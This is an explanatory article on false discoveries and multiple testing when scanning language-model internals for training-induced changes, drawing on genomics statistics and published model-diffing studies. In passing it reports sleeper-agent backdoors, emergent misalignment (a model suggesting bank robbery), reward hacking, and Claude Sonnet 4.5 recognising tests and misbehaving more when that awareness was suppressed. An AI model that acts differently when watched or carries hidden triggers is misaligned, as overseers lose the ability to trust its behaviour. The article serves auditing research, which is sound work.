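# Multiple testing and false discoveries when scanning AI models for changes caused by training

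## What a scan for training-induced changes does, and why it produces false discoveries

Model diffing means comparing two neural networks, usually the same network before and after some training, to find how they differ internally. Developers of language models train a base model on a very large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues point out that many worrying behaviours arise during fine-tuning. Their examples include sycophancy and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task by exploiting a flaw in the grading. An auditor who wants to know what a round of training did to a model therefore has good reason to compare the versions from before and after it.

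The name "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review a new version of a program by reading the lines that differ from the old one (the "diff"). *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to OpenAI's Clarity team, which formulated it in 2018. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post about the team's leader, *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, presents diffing as a way for an overseer to follow a model through training in terms of high-level concepts. If fine-tuning changes only a few things in a network, diffing saves work because the auditor can study just those changes.

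A scan for training-induced changes takes a long list of a model's internal features, scores each one for how much it changed, and reports those that score highly. On a list of a hundred thousand features, some will score highly even though training had no effect on them. Some other methods of comparing models use their outputs instead. *Diff Mining* (2026), for example, compares the scores that two models give to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

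### Where the list of features comes from

Each layer of a language model represents every token of text as a long vector of numbers, called the layer's activations. A single number in that vector seldom matches anything a person could name. Researchers mostly assume that concepts, or features, correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that the vector for one token is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, explain how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. The directions then overlap, so a measurement along one of them also picks up other active features, an effect called interference.

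Nobody knows these directions beforehand, so the auditor trains a separate small network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to estimate them. The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero activation by that feature's learned direction and adds the results to rebuild the original vector. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the feature activations, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Researchers call the set of learned features a dictionary and often call its entries latents.

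A crosscoder, introduced by Lindsey and colleagues, is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one activation per token but two decoder directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. The sparsity penalty increases with the length of each direction separately. If a feature helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, training can reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's base-model direction towards zero, so some features become specific to one model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand features specific to each model.

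### Scoring a feature for change

Four scores are common.

- **Difference in mean activation.** The auditor runs both models on the same text, averages the feature's activation in each, and subtracts.
- **Difference in firing rate.** This is the same subtraction applied to the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all.
- **Relative decoder norm.** For a crosscoder feature, this is the length of its direction in the later model divided by the summed length of both directions: ‖d_after‖ / (‖d_before‖ + ‖d_after‖). A value near 0.5 means that both models share the feature. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, count a feature as exclusive to one model when the value lies below 0.05 or above 0.95.
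- **Similarity to the mean activation difference.** The auditor averages the whole activation vector in each model over the same text and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a single direction that summarises the overall shift, and each feature's score is the cosine of the angle between its own direction and that one.

The two differences are averages over sampled text, so the auditor can estimate their noise from the variation across samples. But one trained crosscoder gives only one relative decoder norm per feature, and the auditor cannot tell from that number how much it would change if the crosscoder were trained again.

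### Tests, errors and the two-by-two table

To decide which scores are high enough to report, the auditor tests, for each feature, the null hypothesis that training did not change it in the way the score measures. The auditor divides each measured change by its standard error to get a z-score, which puts the features on a common scale. The p-value is the probability that an unchanged feature would produce a score at least as extreme as the one observed. If the z-scores of unchanged features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, a p-value below 0.05 means a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96.

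An invented scan makes the arithmetic concrete. It covers 100,000 features, of which training truly changed 500. The z-scores of the 99,500 unchanged features centre on 0 and those of the changed features on 4, both with unit variance. The auditor reports every feature with p below 0.05. On average the outcome is this:

| | Not reported | Reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (null hypothesis true) | 94,525 | 4,975 | 99,500 |
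| Changed (null hypothesis false) | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 94,535 | 5,465 | 100,000 |

The table follows the layout in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995), and its cells define the standard measures of error. Power is the share of real changes that the scan reports, here 490 of 500, or 98 per cent. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of reporting at least one unchanged feature. It is practically 1 here, since 4,975 such reports are expected. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is the share of reported features that are unchanged, here 4,975 of 5,465, or 91 per cent. In a real scan the auditor sees only the bottom row, so they cannot calculate the FDP. A procedure can instead control the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the average of the FDP over imagined repetitions of the scan, with the FDP set to 0 whenever the scan reports nothing.

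If training changed no features, every reported feature is a false discovery, so the FDP is 1 whenever anything is reported, and the FDR equals the FWER. Otherwise, the FDR is less than or equal to the FWER, so a method that controls only the FDR can report more features. Benjamini and Hochberg had screening in mind as one use, such as testing many chemicals as possible drugs, where too many false leads would burden the confirmatory work that follows. An audit is similar because somebody has to examine every reported feature.

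A test with a 5 per cent error rate can produce a list that is 91 per cent wrong because the 5 per cent is a share of the unchanged features, while the 91 per cent is a share of the reported ones. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, warn that people often equate the two. The gap between them depends on how many features really changed. If training had changed 50,000 of the 100,000 features, the same test at the same threshold would yield about 2,500 false reports among 51,500, or 5 per cent. An uncorrected p-value therefore does worst when only a few features in a network have changed, which is also the situation that makes model diffing attractive.

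### Reading only the top of the list

In practice, an auditor sorts the 5,465 features by score and reads only the first hundred or so. This works very well in the invented scan, where the expected number of unchanged features in the top 100 is about 0.13. That number rises to about 114 in the top 500 and about 555 in the top 1,000.

But those figures depend on facts the auditor does not have. If the 500 real changes had been weaker, with z-scores centred on 2, about 61 of the top 100 would be false. If training had changed nothing, all 100 would be false, and their z-scores would run from roughly 3.3 to 4.4, about where a typical real change sits in the original example. A scan produces a top 100 whether or not training changed anything, so to tell a good ranking from a worthless one, the auditor needs to know what scores unchanged features produce and how many of them to expect above the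 cut-off.

Ranking by the raw size of the change, without dividing by its noise, is even less safe. Tusher, Tibshirani and Chu (2001), in *Significance analysis of microarrays applied to the ionizing radiation response*, measured the activity of 6,800 genes in human cells with and without a dose of radiation. Reporting every gene whose activity at least doubled or halved gave 348 genes, and they estimated that 81 per cent of these were false discoveries. Requiring a fourfold change cut the list to 35 genes, of which an estimated 84 per cent were false. Most genes had low activity, where the noise was large relative to the signal and produced large ratios at random, so a stricter cut-off on the ratio still selected noisy genes. Features that fire on only a few tokens probably cause the same problem, because a handful of tokens can change their averages a lot.

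### Chance, biased measurement and irrelevant change

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. They found regions that seemed to respond to human emotion, because they had not corrected for the number of regions tested. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with random weights. Over 300 sentences from film reviews, the researchers correlated many components of the network's activations with whether the review was positive. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, even though the network had learned nothing. The researchers do not expect those correlations to survive a correction for multiple testing. False discoveries that arise by chance, like these, are the easier kind to handle because their number is predictable and a stricter threshold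 reduces it.

More data helps against false discoveries caused by chance, because it moves the z-scores of real changes further from zero and lets the auditor raise the threshold. But it makes false discoveries caused by a biased measurement worse, because the error becomes more statistically significant as tokens are added. Suppose the scanning method itself shifts an unchanged feature's score by a fiftieth of the standard deviation of the token-by-token difference between the two models. That shift moves the feature's z-score by 2 over 10,000 independent tokens and by 20 over a million, at which point no threshold that lets real changes through will keep the feature out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to cases of this sort in interpretability research generally, where an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network.

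There is reason to suspect that learned dictionaries have this bias. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so a good score does not show that a dictionary has found the network's own features. For model diffing, Barez and colleagues warn that the way a crosscoder is trained can make a feature look exclusive to one model when it is not, and advise treating features that look exclusive as hypotheses.

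Finally, a scan can correctly report a change that doesn't help the auditor, because training changes many things at once and most of them may be unrelated to what the auditor fears. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared ordinary models with "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A crosscoder found features connected with the planted behaviour but did not separate them from many unrelated features that also differed. Their own method narrowed one search to 169 features, and they asked the language model Claude to flag any whose most activating text concerned the trigger, deception or the planted phrase. Claude flagged 12 per cent, about 20 features, against 4 per cent in a random sample. The narrowed set was therefore richer in relevant features, though Claude may have missed some among the other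 149 because it saw only fragments of text.

Irrelevant changes need separate treatment because the FDR does not count them as false discoveries. If training changed how a model formats equations, the null hypothesis of no change is false for an equation feature, so reporting that feature is a true discovery. An auditor could therefore hold the FDR at 5 per cent and still report a list of features of which almost none relate to the behaviour under investigation.

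### Why the methods come from genomics

Geneticists ran into this problem around the turn of the century, when new instruments let them measure thousands of genes at once in a small number of samples. Tusher and colleagues had eight measurements for each of their 6,800 genes. They noted that a cut-off of p = 0.01, acceptable in a small experiment, would pick out 100 of 10,000 genes by chance. In older genetic searches, researchers had expected to find one or two relevant sites on the whole genome, so it made sense to guard against even a single false report. Storey and Tibshirani argued that researchers in the newer studies expected many real effects and would miss most of them under such a strict rule. A scan of a language model has much the same form, with features in place of genes, and its users must also choose which errors to tolerate.

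The resemblance ends when researchers need more evidence. Tusher and colleagues wanted further controls, but new experiments were expensive and laborious, so they reshuffled the eight measurements they had. Researchers studying a neural network can randomise its weights and repeat the analysis, which takes little compute. They can edit a feature's activation while the model runs and see how the output changes. They can also continue training several times from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training), changing one factor each time. Barez and colleagues call this a forked-run experiment. Retraining is more expensive, and Barez and colleagues note that the expense is why researchers seldom make controlled changes to training data at realistic scale.

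## How published scans choose the features they report

The auditor in the invented scan compared each z-score with a threshold. Researchers who scan real models mostly use a simpler method. They rank the features by how much each one changed, keep as many from the top as they can examine, and run another test on those.

### OpenAI's persona-features study

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, scanned about 2.1 million latents in OpenAI's GPT-4o to investigate the cause of emergent misalignment. This happens when a model fine-tuned on bad answers in one narrow area starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. One version of GPT-4o, trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

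The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on middle-layer activations from the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of text and allowing 64 active latents per token. They used the same autoencoder for GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, because they expected a brief fine-tuning to leave most of the model's internal directions in place. The scan then had four steps.

1. They ran the models on 44 prompts that might draw out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. For each latent they computed the difference in mean activation between the original and the fine-tuned model, over all tokens outside the system message.
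2. They did this for nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different fields and one on insecure code, and averaged the nine increases. They ranked the latents by this average and kept the top 1,000.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000, which means that they added the latent's direction to the model's activations at every token. The added vector was 0.4 times as long as a typical activation vector. Another model then graded the answers for misalignment.
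4. They took the 40 latents with the strongest effect and tried 15 steering strengths on each, choosing the highest strength that left at most 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. The ten latents that produced the most misalignment at those strengths became the final list.

The strongest of the ten latents fires on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". The next three all concern sarcasm. Adding these directions made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

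The paper numbers each latent by its rank in step 2, so a reader can check how well the ranking predicted the steering results. The ten came from ranks 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. If the size of the increase were unrelated to the effect of steering, about one of the ten would have come from the first hundred. Four did, and they were the four strongest. The ranking was clearly informative, but a team that steered only the top 100 latents would have missed the other six.

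Wang and colleagues report no error rate for their list of 1,000 latents. Their score is a difference in averages that is not divided by its noise, so it is open to the problem that Tusher and colleagues found when they ranked genes by fold change. Averaging over nine models reduces the noise from any single training run, but it does not remove the effects of peculiarities in the 44 prompts, which all nine models received, or changes that any fine-tuning would cause. Comparison with models fine-tuned on correct advice partly addresses the last problem. The change in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, which would not happen if all fine-tuning raised it equally. This is good evidence about that latent, but it does not show how many of the 1,000 would have passed the same test.

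The ranking also depends on the text used to produce it. An auditor who doesn't yet know what behaviour to look for has no prompts chosen to elicit it, so the researchers repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The four strongest latents now ranked 45, 47, 58 and 73. Two of the ten fell outside the top 1,000 and would not have reached the steering step. The researchers call their case a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew the behaviour and could grade it automatically, and the training was so narrow that its effects were likely to be among the largest changes in the model.

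### Decreases and attribution

The first study tested only latents whose activation rose. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, applied the same method to the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most, testing whether adding a latent back to a misaligned model would restore normal behaviour. The latent with the largest fall had the strongest effect. It is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Adding it back brought the misalignment score below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, with under 1 per cent of answers incoherent.

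Many of the best latents on this list could repair a misaligned model but could do little to make the original model misaligned. A scan that kept only increases, and then tested only whether a latent could cause bad behaviour, would have missed them at both steps.

The ten most effective latents ranked 1, 66, 75, 135, 249, 278, 348, 505, 860 and 950. Two of them were in the last 150 of the 1,000 places, about as many as would be expected by chance. There is no sign in these ranks that the useful latents were running out, and there are probably more beyond the thousandth place.

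The cut-off exists because steering takes a lot of compute. With one answer per prompt, steering with 1,000 latents on 44 prompts takes 44,000 answers, while steering with the whole dictionary would take about 92 million. Only the latents ranked above the cut-off get a causal test. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the latents that changed most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so the two-step method can miss the most important ones.

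Their alternative ranks latents by an estimate of their effect on the model's output, and it needs only one model. They collected prompts to which a misaligned model sometimes gave a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one. For each latent they then estimated how much less likely an answer would become if the activation along that latent's direction were at its average level. Running the model again for each of two million latents would cost too much, so they used the gradient, which gives an approximate figure for every latent at once:

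δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

In this formula, d is the latent's direction, a is the activation vector at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation vector over many prompts. The gradient g is how much the answer's loss (the negative logarithm of its probability) changes in response to small changes in the activations. The score δ is large when the latent is unusually active and its activity makes the answer more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged δ over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the acceptable answer's average from the misaligned answer's to focus on what distinguishes the two answers. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly with the activations, so it is inaccurate where the gradient changes much between ā and a.

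One study used 35 pairs of answers to find the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution, and compared them with the 100 whose activation differed most between a misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the latents chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same with 148 pairs from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately. The researchers expect choosing latents by activation difference to work even less well after broader training, because more of the changes will then be irrelevant to any one behaviour.

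The plots also show the typical range of effects from steering with random latents, which is a useful baseline. If such a range covered 95 per cent of random latents, about five in every 100 would still fall outside it, so a handful of exceptions on a list of 100 would mean little. Attribution also needs examples of the behaviour, so it can help an auditor trace a known fault but not discover an unknown one.

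### Scans in Anthropic's model audits

Developers also scan models they are about to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes "internals based diffing" among its studies of how the model's representations changed during training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the main result was that latents related to evaluations, including an "AI safety" latent, fired more often as the model went through post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic's researchers then suppressed such latents by steering. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that this made the model remark much less often that it might be in a test, and in some cases misbehave more.

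Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of tests "grew more salient during training" and that it influences some of the model's behaviour. The steering experiment supports only the claim about influence, because steering a finished model doesn't show how strong a feature was earlier. The evidence for growth is the diffing, together with the observation that the model showed more awareness of evaluations in its behaviour as training progressed.

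Another Anthropic system card has a section on "unsupervised model diffing" followed by one on "targeted feature monitoring". Judging by their names, researchers search everything in the first and watch features they chose beforehand in the second. Choosing beforehand makes the multiple-testing problem much smaller. An auditor who tests 20 preselected features at p < 0.05 should expect at most one false report, compared with nearly 5,000 in the invented scan.

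Anthropic was still interested in wide searches in 2026 because, as *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains, people write the standard tests, so those tests cover only risks that somebody has already thought of. But Anthropic's audits that year also used methods that examine a single model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one network to describe an activation vector in words and another to rebuild the vector from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions pointed to cases where the model took a situation for a test without saying so. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish evaluations from real use. These findings are about a finished model, so they don't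 depend on a null hypothesis of no change, but somebody who reads thousands of descriptions looking for a suspicious one still makes thousands of comparisons.

### Open models, neurons and outputs

Other researchers partly repeated OpenAI's scan on two smaller models whose weights are public, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both on bad medical advice and trained a dictionary of 131,072 features for each of several layers. They scored each feature by its similarity to the mean activation difference, measured at the last token before the model's reply, and kept the top 200 at each layer. Claude labelled these features and rated how relevant each was to misalignment, and the researchers steered with each one while the model answered 32 multiple-choice questions. Using this information, they picked ten features per model by judgement. Switching off those ten considerably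 reduced the rate of misaligned answers without making the answers incoherent.

Many of the features that grew stronger after fine-tuning on bad medical advice also grew stronger after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though usually by less. Without the second model for comparison, these changes would have been attributed to the bad advice, even though ordinary fine-tuning partly explains them.

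A scan does not need a dictionary. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare each neuron in the MLP layers of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. Shone and Dunlap tried the comparison on models with planted behaviours, including backdoors and emergent misalignment, and found that it helps an auditor uncover the hidden behaviour. Because the neurons are part of the network, dictionary training cannot have created the difference, but the auditor still has a very large number of units to compare.

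Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared the audited models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, without examining the models' internals. They tested two methods. In the first, a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes the answers with a sparse autoencoder attached. The researchers rank the autoencoder's features by how much more often they fire on one model's answers than on the other's, and a language model turns the top-ranked features into 40 plain-language hypotheses. In the second, which needs no autoencoder, a language model notes the differences within each pair of answers, a clustering program groups similar notes, and the language model summarises each group as a hypothesis.

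Kempf and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on fresh data. A judge model received a hypothesis and two answers in random order, with no indication of which model the hypothesis favoured, and named the answer that fitted it better or said that neither did. The judge first screened the hypotheses on the original prompts. The researchers then used 500 new prompts to measure each hypothesis's frequency, the share of prompts where it applied, and its accuracy, the share of those where it pointed to the right model. In one test, on a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that this model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice had a frequency of only 3.4 per cent but an accuracy of 100 per cent.

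This design comes close to providing an error rate, although Kempf and colleagues give confidence intervals only for averages over many hypotheses. If the two models did not differ, the judge's verdicts would behave like fair coin tosses. A hypothesis with a frequency of 3.4 per cent applies to 17 of the 500 prompts, and the probability that all 17 verdicts would support it by chance is 1 in 131,072. By contrast, if a hypothesis applies to all 500 prompts, the probability that it would reach an accuracy of at least 55 per cent by chance is about one in 70.

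Some results can be checked more directly. According to both methods, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. The researchers counted and found tables in 13.9 per cent of the preview version's answers, compared with 0.7 per cent of the stable version's.

### When a shortlist needs an error rate

| Scan | Features searched | Text | Score | Kept for follow-up |
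|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 2.1 million latents | 44 prompts | Mean activation increase over nine models | 1,000, then 40, then 10 |
| OpenAI follow-up | About 2 million latents | A small set of open-ended prompts | Mean activation decrease | 1,000, then 10 |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | About 2 million latents | 35 or 148 pairs of answers | Difference in attribution | 100 |
| Repeat on Llama and Qwen | 131,072 features per layer | Medical questions | Similarity to the mean activation difference | 200, then 10 |
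| Kempf and colleagues, SAE method | Features of a third model | 1,000 prompts | Difference in how often the feature fires | 40 hypotheses |

The cut-offs in these scans are round numbers that researchers chose based on labour and convenience, not on an estimate of how high unchanged features would score. Kempf and colleagues, for instance, asked for 40 hypotheses to match the output of the method they were comparing. In every case, the researchers relied on a later check to remove mistakes.

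This practice is reasonable because a shortlist only helps decide which features to test, and a false entry wastes one experiment. If training had changed nothing in the invented scan, an auditor who steered with the top 100 features would have wasted 100 experiments and, provided the check worked, reported nothing. A strict threshold could do more harm by removing a real feature before anyone tested it. Wang and colleagues could discard 990 of their 1,000 candidates, and an FDR for the 1,000 would have added little to what they learned about the toxic persona latent.

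A later check can only rule out the false claims that it tests. Steering tests whether a direction can affect behaviour, so a direction that training never changed might still pass. The final list can therefore include false discoveries, meaning features that did not change.

That matters when someone cites the list as a finding about training. OpenAI concludes from its follow-up that bad-advice fine-tuning suppresses features of the helpful assistant. This is easy to believe for the latent with the largest fall among two million, but the main evidence that the latent in 950th place fell by more than noise would produce is its rank. In the invented scan, a feature in 950th place has about a 94 per cent chance of being unchanged. The chance would be much lower if fine-tuning GPT-4o changed far more than 500 latents, as it may well have, but the ranking alone doesn't show how many changed.

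The defence also fails when an auditor is reassured by a scan that finds nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest using such methods as an early-warning system, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words among the current aims of Anthropic's interpretability team. People doing this kind of work will take comfort when no warning appears. When a scan ranks features, the absence of a warning means only that somebody read the top entries and saw nothing alarming. How reassuring that should be depends on how many real changes rank lower. In the version of the invented scan where the changed features had z-scores centred on 2, the top 100 contained about 39 of them, and an auditor who stopped there would miss the other 461 or so.

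One of the models Kempf and colleagues tested was a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. Both methods produced hypotheses that described real differences, such as shorter and less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption about gender. The researchers then checked the data and found that few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought out the assumption and that the model had never stated it.

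## Stating what counts as a change and what is being sampled

A false discovery is a reported feature whose null hypothesis is true, so an auditor has to state that hypothesis before estimating the error rate. The obvious null hypothesis, that training did not change the feature at all, is false for almost every feature. Once training has altered the weights in one layer, that layer and all later ones compute slightly different activations, so a feature's average almost never stays exactly the same. Given enough text, a test will detect the difference.

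Suppose that each of the 99,500 features called unchanged in the invented scan had really moved by a fifth of a standard error. At p < 0.05, the auditor would report about 5,400 of them instead of 4,975, and probably wouldn't notice the difference. With a hundred times as many independent tokens, the standard errors would be a tenth as large. The same movements would then be two standard errors each, and the auditor would report about 51,000 features. Nobody could use that list, even though none of the features on it would be a false discovery, since they all moved.

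### Testing for a minimum change

*Testing significance relative to a fold-change threshold is a TREAT* (McCarthy and Smyth, 2009) describes the same problem in genetics. A statistical test checks for any difference in a gene's activity, however small, but biologists who call a gene "differentially expressed" usually mean that the difference is worth attention. The paper's method, TREAT, replaces the null hypothesis β = 0 with |β| ≤ τ, where β is the true change and τ is a minimum that the researcher states beforehand.

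Many values of β satisfy this null hypothesis. TREAT calculates the p-value for the one that is hardest to reject, a true change of exactly τ, which makes the test slightly conservative. If x is the estimated change and s its standard error, the formula in the notation of *Topconfects*, a later software package, comes to:

p = P(T > (|x| − τ)/s) + P(T > (|x| + τ)/s)

T follows a t distribution, which is close to normal in large samples. Setting τ to zero gives back the ordinary two-sided test.

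Suppose a feature has an estimated change of 0.12 with a standard error of 0.05, and the minimum is 0.10. The estimate is 2.4 standard errors from zero, so the ordinary test gives p = 0.016. It is only 0.4 standard errors above the minimum, and TREAT gives p = 0.34. A common shortcut is to report everything with p < 0.05 on the ordinary test and an estimate above the minimum. This feature would pass, although there is little evidence that its true change exceeds 0.10. *From reads to genes to pathways*, a guide to analysing gene activity, says the shortcut also favours genes with low activity and fails to control the FDR correctly. In the guide's own example, over 5,000 genes were significant, so it tested for changes greater than 1.5-fold instead.

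McCarthy and Smyth tried TREAT on an experiment that compared how cells responded to two drugs. Testing the ordinary null hypothesis of no difference found 2,025 genes whose response differed after 16 hours, and 24 per cent of those had already differed at 8 hours. Testing against a minimum change of 10 per cent cut the list to 1,320 genes, of which 37 per cent had also differed at 8 hours. Persistence is only indirect evidence that a gene matters, but the higher percentage suggests that most of the genes dropped were uninteresting.

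An auditor who sets a minimum size of change still needs to correct for multiple testing. If the minimum in the original invented scan is one standard error, a feature needs a z-score above about 2.65 to reach p < 0.05. Around 810 unchanged features still pass, along with 456 of the 500 changed ones, so 64 per cent of the features that pass are false discoveries. The minimum becomes more useful as the data grow. With a hundred times as many tokens, the same minimum equals ten standard errors, and features that moved by two standard errors have almost no chance of passing.

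### Choosing the minimum

McCarthy and Smyth advise setting the threshold low enough that any smaller change is definitely of no interest. A gene has to exceed the threshold by some margin to be significant, so a high threshold would exclude many changes that matter. They suggest 10 per cent for most experiments and more when a treatment disturbs a large share of all genes. They also admit that they chose 10 per cent for the drug data partly because it gave about as many genes as an earlier analysis. An auditor should avoid this, because adjusting the minimum to produce a list of a certain length amounts to using a rank cut-off.

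For model features, the auditor has to choose both the size of change that counts and whether to measure it as a ratio or a difference. Neither measure works well alone for firing rates. A feature that goes from firing on one token in a million to two has doubled its rate but is still almost never active. A rise of 0.1 percentage points is trivial for a feature that fires on 20 per cent of tokens, but it is an elevenfold increase for one that fires on 0.01 per cent. A sensible rule might require both a relative change of at least 25 per cent and an absolute change of at least one token in 10,000. The auditor then tests each requirement separately and keeps the larger p-value.

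The units of activations also depend on how the dictionary scales its directions. To put all features on one scale, an auditor can multiply the change in activation by the length of the feature's decoder direction and divide by the length of a typical activation vector. Steering experiments use the same scale, so the auditor could steer with smaller and smaller vectors to find roughly where the output stops responding. An average over all tokens can hide a large change in a rare feature, so it makes sense to average only over tokens where the feature is active in at least one of the models.

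### Checkpoint questions and recipe questions

Besides the size of a change, an auditor needs to state whether the claim is about two particular checkpoints or about a training recipe, meaning the data, the method and the settings. If the claim is that one checkpoint differs from another on a certain kind of text, the auditor samples documents or prompts, because both sets of weights are fixed and only the choice of text is random. Claiming that a recipe causes the change requires sampling training runs. The same recipe produces a different model each time, because a random seed determines the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights.

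The unit of replication is whatever the researcher samples or manipulates independently. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that this may be the model, the prompt or the session, depending on the study. Someone deciding whether to release a model mostly needs to know about that checkpoint, so one training run is enough. But a developer deciding whether to stop using a dataset needs to know about the training recipe, and one run provides a sample of only one.

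More text cannot make up for missing runs. If the auditor trains r models and measures each on the same D documents, the variance of the average change is roughly

σ²(run)/r + σ²(document)/D

where the numerators are the variances between runs and between documents. Extra documents shrink only the second term. With a single run the auditor cannot even estimate the variance between runs, so the standard error leaves it out and looks reassuringly small. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the researchers had been comparing recipes on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, whose size implies a sampling error of 3.4 percentage points either way. They then retrained with nothing changed but the seed, and found that variation from training was about twice as large.

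Several methods account for variation across both seeds and test examples. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which released many retrained copies of the language model BERT, introduced a procedure that resamples both. It can include the seed of the original pre-training as well as that of the fine-tuning. Including the pre-training seed matters because reruns from one base model cannot show what the recipe would do to a different base.

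In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a change to the training recipe altered behaviour, and counted each training run as one sample. They taught Llama-3.3-70B to cheat on coding problems and measured how misaligned it became. Before four of the nine runs, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented such cheating as acceptable, hoping to prevent the misalignment. Misalignment scores were higher in the four runs with the documents (0.37 to 0.55) than in the five without them (0.25 to 0.36). There are 126 ways to divide nine scores into groups of four and five, and only one puts the four highest scores in the group of four, so p = 1/126, or 0.008. This is the smallest p-value the test can give with four runs in one group and five in the other, so adding test questions could not lower it.

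### Why a million tokens are not a million observations

Even for a question about particular checkpoints, the sample is usually smaller than it seems. Tokens from one document share a subject, a language and usually an author, so a feature that fires on one token is more likely to fire on the others. Counting repeated measurements of the same unit as independent units is called pseudoreplication.

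The design effect gives the cost. Suppose each document supplies n tokens, and any two tokens in a document have correlation ρ in the quantity being measured. Each token then adds its own variance plus a share ρ for each of its n − 1 companions, so the variance of the average exceeds that of independent tokens by the factor

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 1,000 tokens per document and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95. Dividing 1,000 by 50.95 leaves about 20 effective observations per document. Longer documents would barely help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 here. If the correlation stays the same, spreading 10,000 tokens over 500 documents instead of ten raises the effective number of observations from about 196 to about 5,100.

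An auditor who ignored this in the invented scan would calculate standard errors about seven times too small. The z-scores of the 99,500 unchanged features would then have a standard deviation of 7.1 instead of 1, and about 78,000 of those features would pass at p < 0.05. About 48,000 would pass even with a z-score threshold of 5.

The correlation between a feature's activations within a document differs from feature to feature. A feature for cookery fires on many tokens in a few documents, while one for commas fires everywhere. The auditor can average each feature within each document and treat those averages as the data, instead of estimating 100,000 correlations.

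Sometimes the document isn't the right unit either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) drew 50 answers to each of eight standard questions, but based inference on the questions rather than on the 400 answers, because answers to the same prompt are correlated. By the same reasoning, the scan by Wang and colleagues had at most 44 independent observations of each model, however many tokens the prompts contained. Cluster-robust standard errors, a common correction for grouped data, are too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With 11 to 20 groups, tests at a nominal 5 per cent level produce false positives 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

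### What happened when biologists counted cells

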